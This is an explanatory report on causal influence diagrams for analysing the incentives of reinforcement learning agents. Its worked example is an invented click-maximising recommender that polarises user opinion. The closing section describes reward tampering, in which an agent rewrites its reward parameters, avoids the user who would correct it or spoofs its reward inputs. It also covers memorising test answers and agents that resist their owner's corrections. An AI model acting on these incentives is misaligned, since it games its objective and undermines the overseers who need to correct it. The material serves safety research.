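# Causal influence diagrams and the incentives of reinforcement learning agents, with recommender systems as the worked case

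## What is a causal influence diagram?

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It shows an agent's decision, the information the agent has when it decides, the parts of the world that the decision affects, and the agent's objective, with arrows for the causal links among them. AI safety researchers use these graphs to work out, before a system is trained, whether it could do better at its objective by influencing a particular part of the world. For example, a CID could show whether a news feed scored on clicks could get more of them by changing its readers' opinions.

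Ordinary influence diagrams date from the 1980s, when decision analysts used them to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used causal influence diagrams to predict how a machine will behave, given its environment and the objective it is trained on. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists some later uses, including analysing recommenders that polarise their users and formally defining honesty, deception and manipulation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the notation to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

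### Reinforcement learning and recommenders

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by reward. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state that depends on the old state and on the action. The agent's policy is the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does. Training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

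E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

A recommender fits this description well. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe one they built at Pinterest. The state combines a numerical summary of the user's interests with the latest items the user saw and the reaction to each. The action is one item out of hundreds of millions. The reward is a weighted sum of the predicted chances of reactions such as saving or hiding an item, and the engineers choose the weights. The team trained the policy in a simulator, then ran it on a video streaming platform, where it raised the number of videos users watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. They report that reinforcement learning was still rarely deployed at that scale, and that most large recommenders simply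 predicted the user's immediate reaction and showed whatever scored highest.

The reward can be cruder than Pinterest's. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) train a music recommender with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for a like plus a tenth of the fraction of the track that the user listened to. They also point out that a contextual bandit, a common and simpler type of learner, handles the single-step version of the same problem. In that version, a user arrives, the system acts and receives a reward, and the action does not affect who arrives next.

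Most theory about CIDs also deals with a single step. This can include longer processes, since Everitt and colleagues note that choosing a whole policy for such a process counts as a single decision. Still, whether a recommender collects reward over one step or many matters a good deal for users' preferences.

### Causal models and interventions

To evaluate an action, one has to know what it causes, and correlations are a poor guide to that. The standard tool is the structural causal model, which Judea Pearl developed. Each variable in the model has a function that computes its value from its direct causes (its "parents") and a noise term that represents everything the model leaves out. A probability distribution over the noise terms completes the model. Sampling the noise terms and then computing each variable after its parents produces one possible world.

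An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x. All the other functions stay the same, so the intervention can affect only X and the variables downstream of it. Conditioning on X = x, by contrast, only selects the cases where X happened to equal x. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler. Finding the sprinkler on is evidence about the season, and so about rain, but switching it on yourself is not.

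The difference between observing and intervening can be large enough to reverse a decision. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a clinic with two treatments, where patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth and treatment B to everyone else. Under A, a patient recovers if younger than 0.4. Under B the cut-off is lower, say 0.2, so B is the worse treatment. In the records, however, nobody on A recovered, because they were all too old, while a quarter of those on B did. An agent that learned from these records would prescribe B. But giving everyone A, written do(A), cures 40% of patients, while do(B) cures only 20%. Logs from a feed that showed heated posts mainly to people who already enjoyed an argument would be misleading in the same way.

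### Nodes and arrows

A CID is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that following its arrows never leads back to the starting node. If today's opinion affects tomorrow's posts and tomorrow's posts affect opinion again, each day's opinion needs its own node.

The nodes come in three types. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else (*Agent Incentives* calls these "structure nodes"). *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws them as squares, diamonds and circles respectively. If there are several utility nodes, the agent maximises the expected sum of their values.

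An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which marks something the agent can observe before it acts. The policy can use only those observations, so leaving out a link shows that the agent can't observe that variable before it acts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The right intake depends on physical activity, but the only information link comes from the step count on a fitness tracker, so the program has to use steps as a proxy for activity.

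The running example and its numbers are invented for this report. A user starts with a mild opinion on some political question. A recommender observes that opinion and shows either a neutral or a provocative batch of posts, which may leave the opinion mild or make it strong. The user then clicks or doesn't, and the recommender's utility is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

| Posts | Chance that the opinion becomes strong | Click rate if mild | Click rate if strong | Expected clicks |
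|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Provocative | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The CID for this example has one decision node (the posts), one utility node (the click) and two chance nodes (the original opinion and the later opinion). An information link runs from the original opinion to the posts. Causal arrows run from the original opinion and the posts to the later opinion, and from the posts and the later opinion to the click.

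### From the graph to an optimal policy

The graph contains no numbers, only a record of which variables may depend on which, and a function may ignore one of its inputs. A missing path in a CID can therefore rule out an incentive, but an existing path means only that the incentive is possible.

Calculating numerical results requires a structural causal influence model (SCIM), which is a CID together with a function for every variable except the decision, and a distribution over the noise. In the example, two ten-sided dice can supply the noise. The first die determines the opinion, which becomes strong on a roll of 1 after neutral posts and on any roll from 1 to 8 after provocative posts. The second die determines the click in the same way, using the rates in the table. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) defines the noise terms as independent of one another, so a hidden common cause of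 two variables has to appear in the graph as a node.

The decision has no function, and that gap is the whole difference between a SCIM and an ordinary causal model. Until something fills it, "how often does the user click?" has no answer. A policy fills it. Put "always show neutral posts" in the empty slot and the result is a structural causal model like any other, in which the click rate is

0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.42.

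With "always show provocative posts" it is

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.62.

An optimal policy is any policy that maximises expected utility. Policies may be random, so a recommender can provoke with any probability p. Its expected number of clicks is 0.42 + 0.20p, which is largest at p = 1, so a recommender that maximises clicks always provokes.

It does so even though provocative posts are the worse choice for a user whose mind doesn't change. If we intervene to hold the later opinion at mild, neutral posts do better, 0.40 to 0.30. So the provocative batch leads because it changes the user's opinion.

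We can also use the completed model to distinguish observing a user's opinion from setting it. Suppose the recommender chooses between the two batches by tossing a fair coin. Among users who end up with a strong opinion, about 69% click. If we set every user's opinion to strong directly, 65% would click. The observed figure is higher because users with strong opinions are more likely to have seen the provocative batch, which gets more clicks from such users than the neutral batch does.

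### Why the arrows have to be causal

Arrows between chance nodes carry less meaning in an ordinary influence diagram than in a causal one. Heckerman and Shachter, in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (2013), call them relevance arcs. The missing arcs carry the information, because each one means that two variables are independent once one knows certain others. Graphs with quite different arrows can represent the same independencies. Kaddour and colleagues show a version of the sprinkler graph with an arrow from slippery pavement to rain. This graph describes the statistics correctly, but if read causally, it wrongly implies that pouring oil on the pavement could change the chance of rain.

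Heckerman and Shachter also defined a "canonical form" of influence diagram that does represent causation, but only for the effects of the decision. Everitt and colleagues argue in *Agent Incentives* that this is too weak for studying incentives, and they give an abstract counterexample that can be adapted to the feed. Suppose provocative posts always produced a strong opinion and neutral posts never did. One could then draw the click as depending on the opinion or on the posts alone. Both diagrams would be in canonical form and give identical probabilities under every policy, but they imply different results if the opinion changed while the posts stayed the same. We need to know which result is correct to tell whether the recommender gains through the opinion or only happens to change it. A diagram without causal arrows can still show which variables an agent would gain by observing, but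 it can't answer questions about control.

This makes a CID more demanding than a statistical model, because whoever draws it must already know the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues reply that much of this structure follows from design choices, which is true for some arrows. Engineers decide what the recommender observes and what it is rewarded for. But they don't decide whether posts change people's opinions, so that arrow needs separate evidence.

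### What "incentive" means

In this literature, an incentive is a property of an objective and an environment taken together. It exists when some way of behaving would raise the score, whatever the system's motives. The table in the example shows an incentive to shift the user's opinion, which would exist even if the recommender picked its posts at random or had not been built yet.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive can be present without being revealed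 or pursued. For example, if some users are easier to predict than others, a recommender scored on its predictions could gain by driving the difficult ones away, but an algorithm that never registers how its choices affect who comes back may not learn to do so. A CID provides evidence about whether an incentive is present, but at most indirect evidence about whether it is revealed or pursued.

A system can also have an incentive, and even pursue it, without understanding what it is doing. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues deliberately leave open what sort of agent could exploit the ways of getting reward that a diagram reveals. Such an agent might need sophisticated causal reasoning, or trial and error might be enough. A click-maximiser could settle on the provocative batch by trying both and counting clicks, without any internal representation of opinions.

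Readers can also infer too much from the absence of an incentive. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer a system without either incentive, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument, and a system that worked to prevent this would create a different problem.

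An influence diagram can represent either the true causal structure or the one that a learning algorithm in effect optimises. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, use diagrams for the structure being optimised and note that it may differ from the true one. Suppose the recommender in the running example predicted clicks from the posts and the user's current opinion, and treated that opinion as fixed. It would be optimising a diagram with no arrow from posts to opinion. For a mild user, it would compare 0.40 for the neutral batch with 0.30 for the provocative one and show the neutral batch, although the provocative one earns more in the real environment.

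## How does a diagram show what an agent has an incentive to control?

In the running example, the table of click rates was enough to show that provocative posts win by changing opinions. Usually nobody has such a table, only the graph. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four properties that a variable in a diagram can have, and give a test for each that uses only the arrows. *Value of information* concerns what an agent would gain by knowing, and the *response incentive* concerns what it would react to. *Value of control* and the *instrumental control incentive* both concern what it would gain by changing. The instrumental control incentive matters most for recommenders, but it is easier to understand after the other three.

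So far, every user has started with a mild opinion. Suppose instead that half of the users start with a strong opinion and keep it whatever they see. These users click on neutral posts 60% of the time and on provocative posts 70% of the time. The recommender still gets the most clicks from both groups by always showing provocative posts, and it can expect (0.62 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.66 clicks per user.

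### Value of information

The value of information of a variable X is how much higher the agent's best achievable expected utility is when it observes X before deciding than when it doesn't. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), gives the example of a player who earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. Seeing the coin before guessing raises the player's expected earnings from 0.5 to 1, so the value of information is 0.5. The concept makes sense only for variables that the decision doesn't affect, since an arrow from a consequence of the decision back into the decision would form a loop.

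In the feed, the user's original opinion has no value of information. Provocative posts are best for both kinds of user, so a recommender that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would do just as well.

One change to the numbers reverses this. Suppose provocative posts put off users who arrive with strong opinions, so that 80% of them become mild, while neutral posts leave them all strong. Provoking such a user now gets 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.38 clicks, against 0.60 for neutral posts. A recommender that observes the original opinion provokes only the mild users and averages 0.61 clicks. Without that observation, it must treat everyone alike, and its best option is to show neutral posts, which average 0.51. Observing the original opinion therefore now adds 0.10 clicks per user.

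Both versions of the feed have the same graph, so a test on the graph can only identify variables that would be worthless to observe whatever the numbers are.

### d-separation

The test for such variables relies on d-separation, a criterion that Verma and Pearl published in 1988. It settles whether learning one variable could tell us anything about another, when we already know certain others. Take every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check each stretch of three nodes along it:

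- A chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) is open unless we know B.
- A collider (A → B ← C) is closed unless we know B or something downstream of B.

A path is open if all its stretches are open. If no path between two variables is open, they are d-separated, and so they are statistically independent given what we know, whatever probabilities we attach to the diagram.

The rule for colliders is counterintuitive, and the coin game helps to explain it. In a game with two fair coins, A and B, the player has to guess B and can see a light that comes on when the coins match. Seeing only the light doesn't help, because it is on half the time however B landed. Seeing only coin A doesn't help either, but seeing both reveals B. In the graph, the light is a collider between the coins, and seeing it opens the path from A to B. Coin A therefore has value of information only for a player who sees the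 light.

To test a variable X for value of information, treat the decision and all observations other than X as known. Then look for an open path from X to a utility node downstream of the decision. (Utilities that the decision can't affect don't count, since knowing about them couldn't improve the choice.) In symbols, X is worthless to observe if

X ⊥ U_D | (observations other than X, and D),

where D is the decision, U_D stands for the utility nodes downstream of it, and ⊥ means "is d-separated from".

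Everitt and colleagues turned this into a walk around the graph in their 2019 paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives*:

1. Mark the decision and every observation except X.
2. Walk forward along the arrows from the decision to a utility node.
3. From there, try to reach X, starting out backwards, against the arrows. A backward walk may not pass through a marked node, but it can turn forward at any point.
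4. A forward walk may not pass through a marked node either. On reaching one, it turns backward.

If some walk reaches X, the graph *admits* value of information for X, meaning that at least one model with this graph has it.

The same paper applies the test to an extended version of the program that recommends a calorie intake. The program now sees both the step count and an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker computes from the step count alone. To test the estimate, we mark the decision and the step count. We can go back from the user's fitness to physical activity and then forward to the step count, but we have to turn back there, so we never reach the estimate. To test the step count, we leave it unmarked, and the same path reaches it.

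The program therefore loses nothing if we delete the information link from the estimate. Such links are called nonrequisite, and deleting all of them produces the *minimal reduction* of the graph. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues prove that when there is a single decision, some optimal policy ignores all the nonrequisite observations at once. In that case, two observations can't both be nonrequisite only because each makes the other redundant.

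### Response incentives

An agent has a response incentive on a variable when every optimal policy responds to it. More exactly, for each optimal policy, some intervention on the variable must change the decision under some setting of the noise. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in an Alignment Forum post that the policy stays fixed during the intervention, so the agent can't adapt it to the change. The agent needn't observe the variable directly, since a change to the variable can affect the decision through something the agent does observe.

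The graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. *Agent Incentives* illustrates this with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, high school affects education, and education affects the eventual grade. Gender affects only the prediction. The model's utility is its accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades.

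We first look for useless links. The only arrow out of gender leads to the prediction, which counts as known because it is the decision. This closes the path from gender to accuracy, so we delete the link from gender to the prediction. High school has another path to accuracy, through education and the actual grade. The model observes neither, so this path is open and we keep the link.

We then look for directed paths to the decision in the remaining graph, and find one from race through high school to the predicted grade. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the model. It admits none on gender, which is an input.

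Response incentives matter for counterfactual fairness, the standard that a decision about a person should have been the same if a sensitive attribute such as race had been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this standard exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. An older test checks only for a path from the attribute to the decision, so it flags gender as well as race. A predictor in this example could discriminate by gender, but doing so would not improve its performance.

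The suggested fix is to withhold the high school from the model, which removes the path from race. But in this diagram, that would leave gender as the only input, and gender doesn't help predict grades, so an optimal predictor could predict the same grade for every applicant.

The fix also gives race a value of information, because race could add nothing while the model had the high school as an input. If the model now regained information about race, perhaps through another input that correlates with it, it would use that information. So a designer who wants to keep a decision independent of an attribute should check both properties.

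In other cases designers want the agent to have a response incentive, for example on an instruction to shut down. But as Everitt and colleagues point out, the graph shows only whether the agent has an incentive to respond, not whether its response would be the right one.

### From value of control to instrumental control

A variable has positive value of control if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by choosing the variable's function as well as its own policy. In symbols, the condition is

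max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g],

where π is the policy and g is the new function for X, which can use only X's existing parents and noise. In the coin game, a player who can't see the coin but can set it to heads earns 1 instead of 0.5.

The graph admits value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction, which leaves out useless information links, has a directed path from X to a utility node. The path can run through the decision. Everitt and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who checks the weather forecast before watering his lawn. He would gain by making the forecast more accurate, even though it affects the grass only through his decision to water. Controlling whether his newspaper arrives would gain him nothing, because the only path from the newspaper to the grass runs through a useless information link.

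In the feed, setting every user's later opinion to strong would raise expected clicks from 0.66 to 0.70. Setting every user's original opinion to strong would have the same effect, but the recommender can't do that because users form their original opinions before it acts.

The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues nevertheless counted such cases as incentives, calling positive value of control an "intervention incentive" and positive value of information an "observation incentive". *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, objected that this was too broad. Under these definitions, a chess program has an intervention incentive on whether the other player resigns at once, even when none of its moves could cause that. A pilot would have an observation incentive on the altitude even if the altimeter were broken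 beyond repair. Knowing about these incentives does little to help predict what the program or the pilot will do.

Carey and colleagues replaced the intervention incentive with a "control incentive", which *Agent Incentives* later renamed the instrumental control incentive. A variable can have this incentive only if the agent's decision affects the variable and the variable affects the agent's utility. In their example, a lecturer who cares about test results is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer would gain by preventing illness, which keeps students away, but illness has no control incentive because the decision doesn't affect who falls ill. Attendance can have one because it does depend on the decision.

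The formal definition uses a nested counterfactual. Let U_{X_d} be the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the actual decision kept its effects by every other route. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the agent has observed, if for every optimal policy some d makes

E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

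We can calculate this for the feed. Take a user who arrives with a mild opinion. The optimal policy shows provocative posts and earns 0.62. The alternative decision is neutral posts, after which the user's opinion would become strong with probability 0.1. So we show the provocative posts but give the user the opinion that neutral posts would have left:

0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34.

Since 0.34 differs from 0.62, there is an instrumental control incentive on the later opinion. Because 0.34 is also lower than the 0.42 that neutral posts get by themselves, provocative posts would go from leading neutral posts by 0.20 to trailing them by 0.08 without their effect on opinion.

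A user who arrives with a strong opinion still has one after either batch, so both sides of the comparison are 0.70 and the agent has no incentive to control the opinion. This is why the definition refers to what the agent has observed.

Everitt and colleagues describe the same calculation as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the agent's choice in the first copy affects its utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

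A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In the feed, the later opinion and the click lie on such paths, but the original opinion doesn't. The incentive to control clicks is harmless, since getting clicks is the recommender's job, but a designer would want to remove the incentive to control opinions. *Agent Incentives* proposes doing so by rewarding predicted clicks instead of actual ones.

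The word "control" here covers effects that lower the agent's utility as well as effects that raise it, because the definition requires only a difference in utility. Suppose videos that play automatically earn more clicks at once but also annoy users, who then click less. If autoplay is still the best choice overall, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood, even though the effect on mood reduces the recommender's clicks.

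The incentive also differs slightly from intent. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the best policy's effect on a variable is intended if a worse policy would do as well as the best one when guaranteed that same effect. In the feed, neutral posts shown to a mild user whose opinion is as provocative posts would have left it earn 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.56, less than the 0.62 that provocative posts earn. Carey adds a reverse version, in which the effect is intended if the best policy would do no better than the worse one without it. Without their effect on opinion, provocative posts earn 0.34, less than the 0.42 that neutral posts earn. So the recommender intends to change the user's opinion under Carey's definition but not under the older one, even though both definitions have the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive.

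### Soundness and completeness

Each of the four tests is sound and complete. A test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has the incentive. It is complete if, whenever it doesn't rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it, so no other test that uses only the graph can correctly rule out more incentives.

To prove soundness for the instrumental control incentive, suppose there is no path from the decision through X to a utility. Then either the decision can't affect X, so X would have had the same value under any other decision, or X can't affect the utility. In both cases, giving X the value it would have had under another decision leaves the utility unchanged, whatever functions relate the variables, so there is no instrumental control incentive on X.

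To prove completeness, suppose there is such a path. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under 0, the utility drops to 0. This model has the incentive, so the graph can't rule it out.

Completeness is harder to prove for value of information. An open path shows that X and the utility can be statistically dependent, but an agent might still have no use for X. For example, X might predict how widely the utility varies without predicting which action has the highest expected utility. Everitt and colleagues solve this with a construction like the coins and the light. They use a row of hidden coins, let the agent's other observations show only whether neighbouring coins match, and reward the agent for matching the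 last coin. X reveals the first coin, and without X the other observations don't help the agent match the last one.

These guarantees say nothing about which model is the true one. In the feed, the verdict of the graph and the verdict of the numbers often differ:

| Variable | Property | Does the graph allow it? | Is it present with the feed's numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | Value of information | Yes | No |
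| Original opinion | Response incentive | Yes | No |
| Original opinion | Value of control | Yes | Yes (0.70 against 0.66) |
| Original opinion | Instrumental control incentive | No | No |
| Later opinion | Response incentive | No | No |
| Later opinion | Value of control | Yes | Yes (0.70 against 0.66) |
| Later opinion | Instrumental control incentive | Yes | Yes, for users who arrive mild (0.34 against 0.62) |

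Carey lists as an open question how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it, but notes that the answer is known for d-separation, where variables joined by an open path are dependent in almost all models.

In the feed example, the answer seems to vary between the four concepts. For a mild user, the effect that runs through opinion is the product of two differences. Provocative posts raise the chance of a strong opinion by 0.7, and a strong opinion raises the click rate on provocative posts by 0.4, so the effect is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, the gap between 0.62 and 0.34. The product is zero only if one of the differences is zero, so almost any numbers would produce an instrumental control incentive. Value of information is less robust, because if all the click rates changed slightly, provocative posts would still be best for every user and observing the original opinion would still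 be worthless.

A path through the user's opinion is therefore good evidence that some incentive exists, but no evidence that the incentive is large. The test would give the same result if provocative posts changed only one opinion in a million. Everitt and colleagues accept that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives.

### Side effects

A recommender can also change opinions without gaining anything from the change. Suppose clicks depended only on the posts, with provocative posts getting 0.62 and neutral posts 0.42. The diagram would then have no path from opinion to clicks, so there would be no instrumental control incentive on opinion. But the best policy would still show everyone provocative posts, which would leave 80% of the mild users with strong opinions, compared with 10% under neutral posts.

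Carey introduces the *impact incentive* to cover such cases. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves it further than a chosen threshold, under a chosen measure of distance, from where a baseline policy would have put it. In the feed, suppose the baseline policy shows neutral posts, and let the distance be 1 if the two policies leave a user with different opinions and 0 otherwise. A ten-sided die determines a mild user's opinion, and the two policies lead to different opinions on rolls of 2 to 8, so the average distance is 0.7.

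A graph admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if they are on separate branches. This is a much weaker condition than requiring X to lie on a path to the utility. Any decision worth analysing affects some utility, so in practice every variable the decision can affect meets the condition. The test will therefore rule out very few variables in a real recommender.

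Designers could respond by penalising the agent for moving a variable away from its baseline. Carey points out that such a penalty creates an instrumental control incentive where there may have been none before, because the agent gains by keeping the variable near the baseline. If the variable is the user's opinion, the agent would have a reason to counteract even changes it did not cause.

Whether an effect counts as a side effect or an instrument also depends on how we draw the agent. Carey's example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method in which the system learns to estimate the total reward that each action will lead to and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, the next state of the world lies on a path from action to reward, so it can have an instrumental control incentive.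 If we draw only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate, which depends on the current state and the action. The next state is then a side effect, even though the system and its influence on the world are the same in both diagrams.

The impact incentive is still there when the diagram is redrawn this way, which is a point in its favour. But the example should make us cautious about any claim that a system has no instrumental control incentive, because such a claim depends on where the agent's boundary lies as well as on the arrows.

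### More than one decision

All the theorems so far assume a single decision, while a real feed picks new posts every day. We could treat the whole policy as one decision, but Everitt and colleagues point out that we then can't say which day's posts the incentive applies to, and that this method works only with one agent. Their alternative is to study one decision at a time and assume that all the others follow fixed policies. However, those policies may change. For example, an opponent who learns that you have better information may play more cautiously, which can leave you worse off than if you didn't have it.

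Carey shows why the other decisions matter even with one agent. An agent has to open a combination lock with the code 9-9, choosing one digit at a time. If it has set the first digit to 9, there is an instrumental control incentive on the second digit. If it has set the first digit to 8, there is no such incentive, because no second digit will open the lock.

So a claim about an incentive at one decision has to specify what happens at the other decisions. Carey distinguishes four versions, in which the incentive exists under every policy, every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy. In the lock example, the incentive exists under every optimal policy but not under every policy.

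The single-decision tests can still rule incentives out. Carey proves that if we replace all the other decisions with chance nodes and the test then finds no response, impact or instrumental control incentive, none of the four versions can exist. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive no matter how long a feed runs. He doesn't prove completeness for these cases, so another test might rule out more incentives.

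*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a complete test for value of information in diagrams with several decisions, provided the diagram is "soluble". A diagram is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that the agent can always find the best rule for each one without knowing what rules it followed at the earlier ones. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done meets this condition, and one that forgets can still meet it if what it forgets no longer matters.

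Van Merwijk and colleagues' test deletes useless information links one at a time, because deleting one link can make another useless. Suppose that on Monday a feed observes a user's interests and assigns the user a label. On Tuesday it observes both the interests and the label, and chooses posts to suit the interests. The label adds no useful information on Tuesday, so we delete the link from the label to Tuesday's decision. Monday's decision then has no effect on utility, so the link from the interests to that decision is useless too. Every order of deletion ends with the same graph. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that any surviving information link from a chance node has positive value of information in at least one model.

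The proof doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions, and the test fails in that case. Suppose Tuesday's posts have to match Monday's. The test keeps the link from Monday's decision to Tuesday's, but the agent doesn't need that link because it could plan the same posts for both days in advance.

Diagrams that aren't soluble are harder to analyze. For example, one program might pick a post's headline and another its image, with the same objective but without seeing each other's choice. The best rule for headlines depends on the rule for images and vice versa, so neither can be solved first. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) examined a proposed test for such cases in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. They proved that some of its conditions are necessary, in the sense that an observation can be valuable when they fail. It is not yet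 known whether the remaining conditions are also necessary.

The tests are mechanical, so software can run them. Everitt and colleagues point to PyCID, an open-source Python implementation of causal influence diagrams. Van Merwijk and colleagues released open-source code for their test.

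## When does an agent gain by changing its own reward signal?

The path test works for anything we can draw as a node, including the agent's own reward function. Most reinforcement learning diagrams leave that function out because they treat it as fixed. In practice it is usually a program, and an agent that can affect the computer running it may be able to change the program. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues added the reward function to the diagram and looked for paths through it.

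### The path through the reward function

Each step t has a state Sₜ, an action Aₜ and a reward Rₜ. Everitt and colleagues add a node Θₜ for the parameters of the reward function the system actually uses, such as how many points it gives for a delivered parcel. The reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ) depends on the state and these parameters. Another node, Θ*, holds the true reward parameters, with which the function would reward what the user wants.

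The running parameters can change from one step to the next. Arrows enter Θ₂ from Θ₁, because parameters persist unless something alters them, and from Θ*, because the user makes corrections. Arrows also enter it from the first state and the first action, because the agent may interfere. The agent's first action can therefore raise the next reward along either of these paths:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

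The agent can influence its reward by changing the world, along the upper path, or by changing what the reward function rewards, along the lower path. A change to the function can also last, because Θ₂ affects Θ₃, which affects the next reward. The lower path runs from a decision through Θ₂ to a utility node, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the reward function. The agent would not have this incentive if the function already gave the maximum reward in every state, because changing it could not increase the reward.

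Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so θ_diamond should be 1 and θ_rock should be −1. The grid mistakenly starts with these values swapped. The agent corrects both by walking over the user's square, and it can flip either parameter between 1 and −1 by walking over that parameter's square. With the correct values, a diamond in the goal area earns 1 per step, and adding a rock reduces that to 0. If the agent sets both parameters to 1, the same diamond and rock earn 2. A standard agent's best policy is therefore to set both to 1 and then collect everything.

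This counts as tampering only because the designer regards the parameter squares as the reward function and assumes that the agent will leave them alone and won't walk around the user. If we had described the same squares as switches in a puzzle, flipping them would be good play. So whoever draws the diagram has to say which part of the world is the reward function and which influences on it are legitimate.

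### Tampering with the function, the feedback or the inputs

An agent could tamper with its reward function directly, by changing the function's code or output. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

Many reward functions learn from human feedback, which gives the agent another way to influence them. It could send false feedback, or avoid the person who would have corrected it, as an agent does in the grid if it walks around the user. Everitt and colleagues treat this feedback tampering as a kind of tampering with the function, because both work through Θ. (Changing a user's preferences so that the user is easier to please is a related problem, but there the agent alters a person instead of a program.)

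An agent that tampers with the inputs to its reward function leaves the function intact but gives it false information. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. To show this in the diagram, we add a node for what the reward function observes and another for how those observations relate to the world. The new path runs from the action to that relation, then to the observation, and then to the reward.

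An agent can also get undeserved reward without tampering. If we reward a program for passing ten known tests, it can store the ten answers. The reward function and its inputs still work as we built them, but we rewarded the wrong thing, so preventing tampering doesn't fix the problem.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was for the agent to predict the states that a plan would lead to and score all of them with the reward function it has now. At step k, the agent maximises

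R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

A standard agent's reward depends on whichever reward function is running when it reaches each state. The new objective removes the arrows from later parameters to the rewards that the agent counts, so those rewards all depend on Θₖ. The agent can't influence Θₖ because its value was fixed before the agent acted.

The agent's own later actions are still a difficulty. If the user changes the function tomorrow, the agent will pursue something else tomorrow, and may clear away the rocks that it spent today collecting. An agent that foresees this has an incentive to prevent it, along the path

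A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

The agent's current action affects its later reward function, which affects its later actions and therefore the states that its current function will score. Everitt and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, the agent's only remaining incentive is to preserve its current function. In the grid, such an agent avoids both the parameter squares and the user, and keeps collecting rocks. This design protects a good reward function from accidental changes, but it also makes it harder for the owner to correct a bad one.

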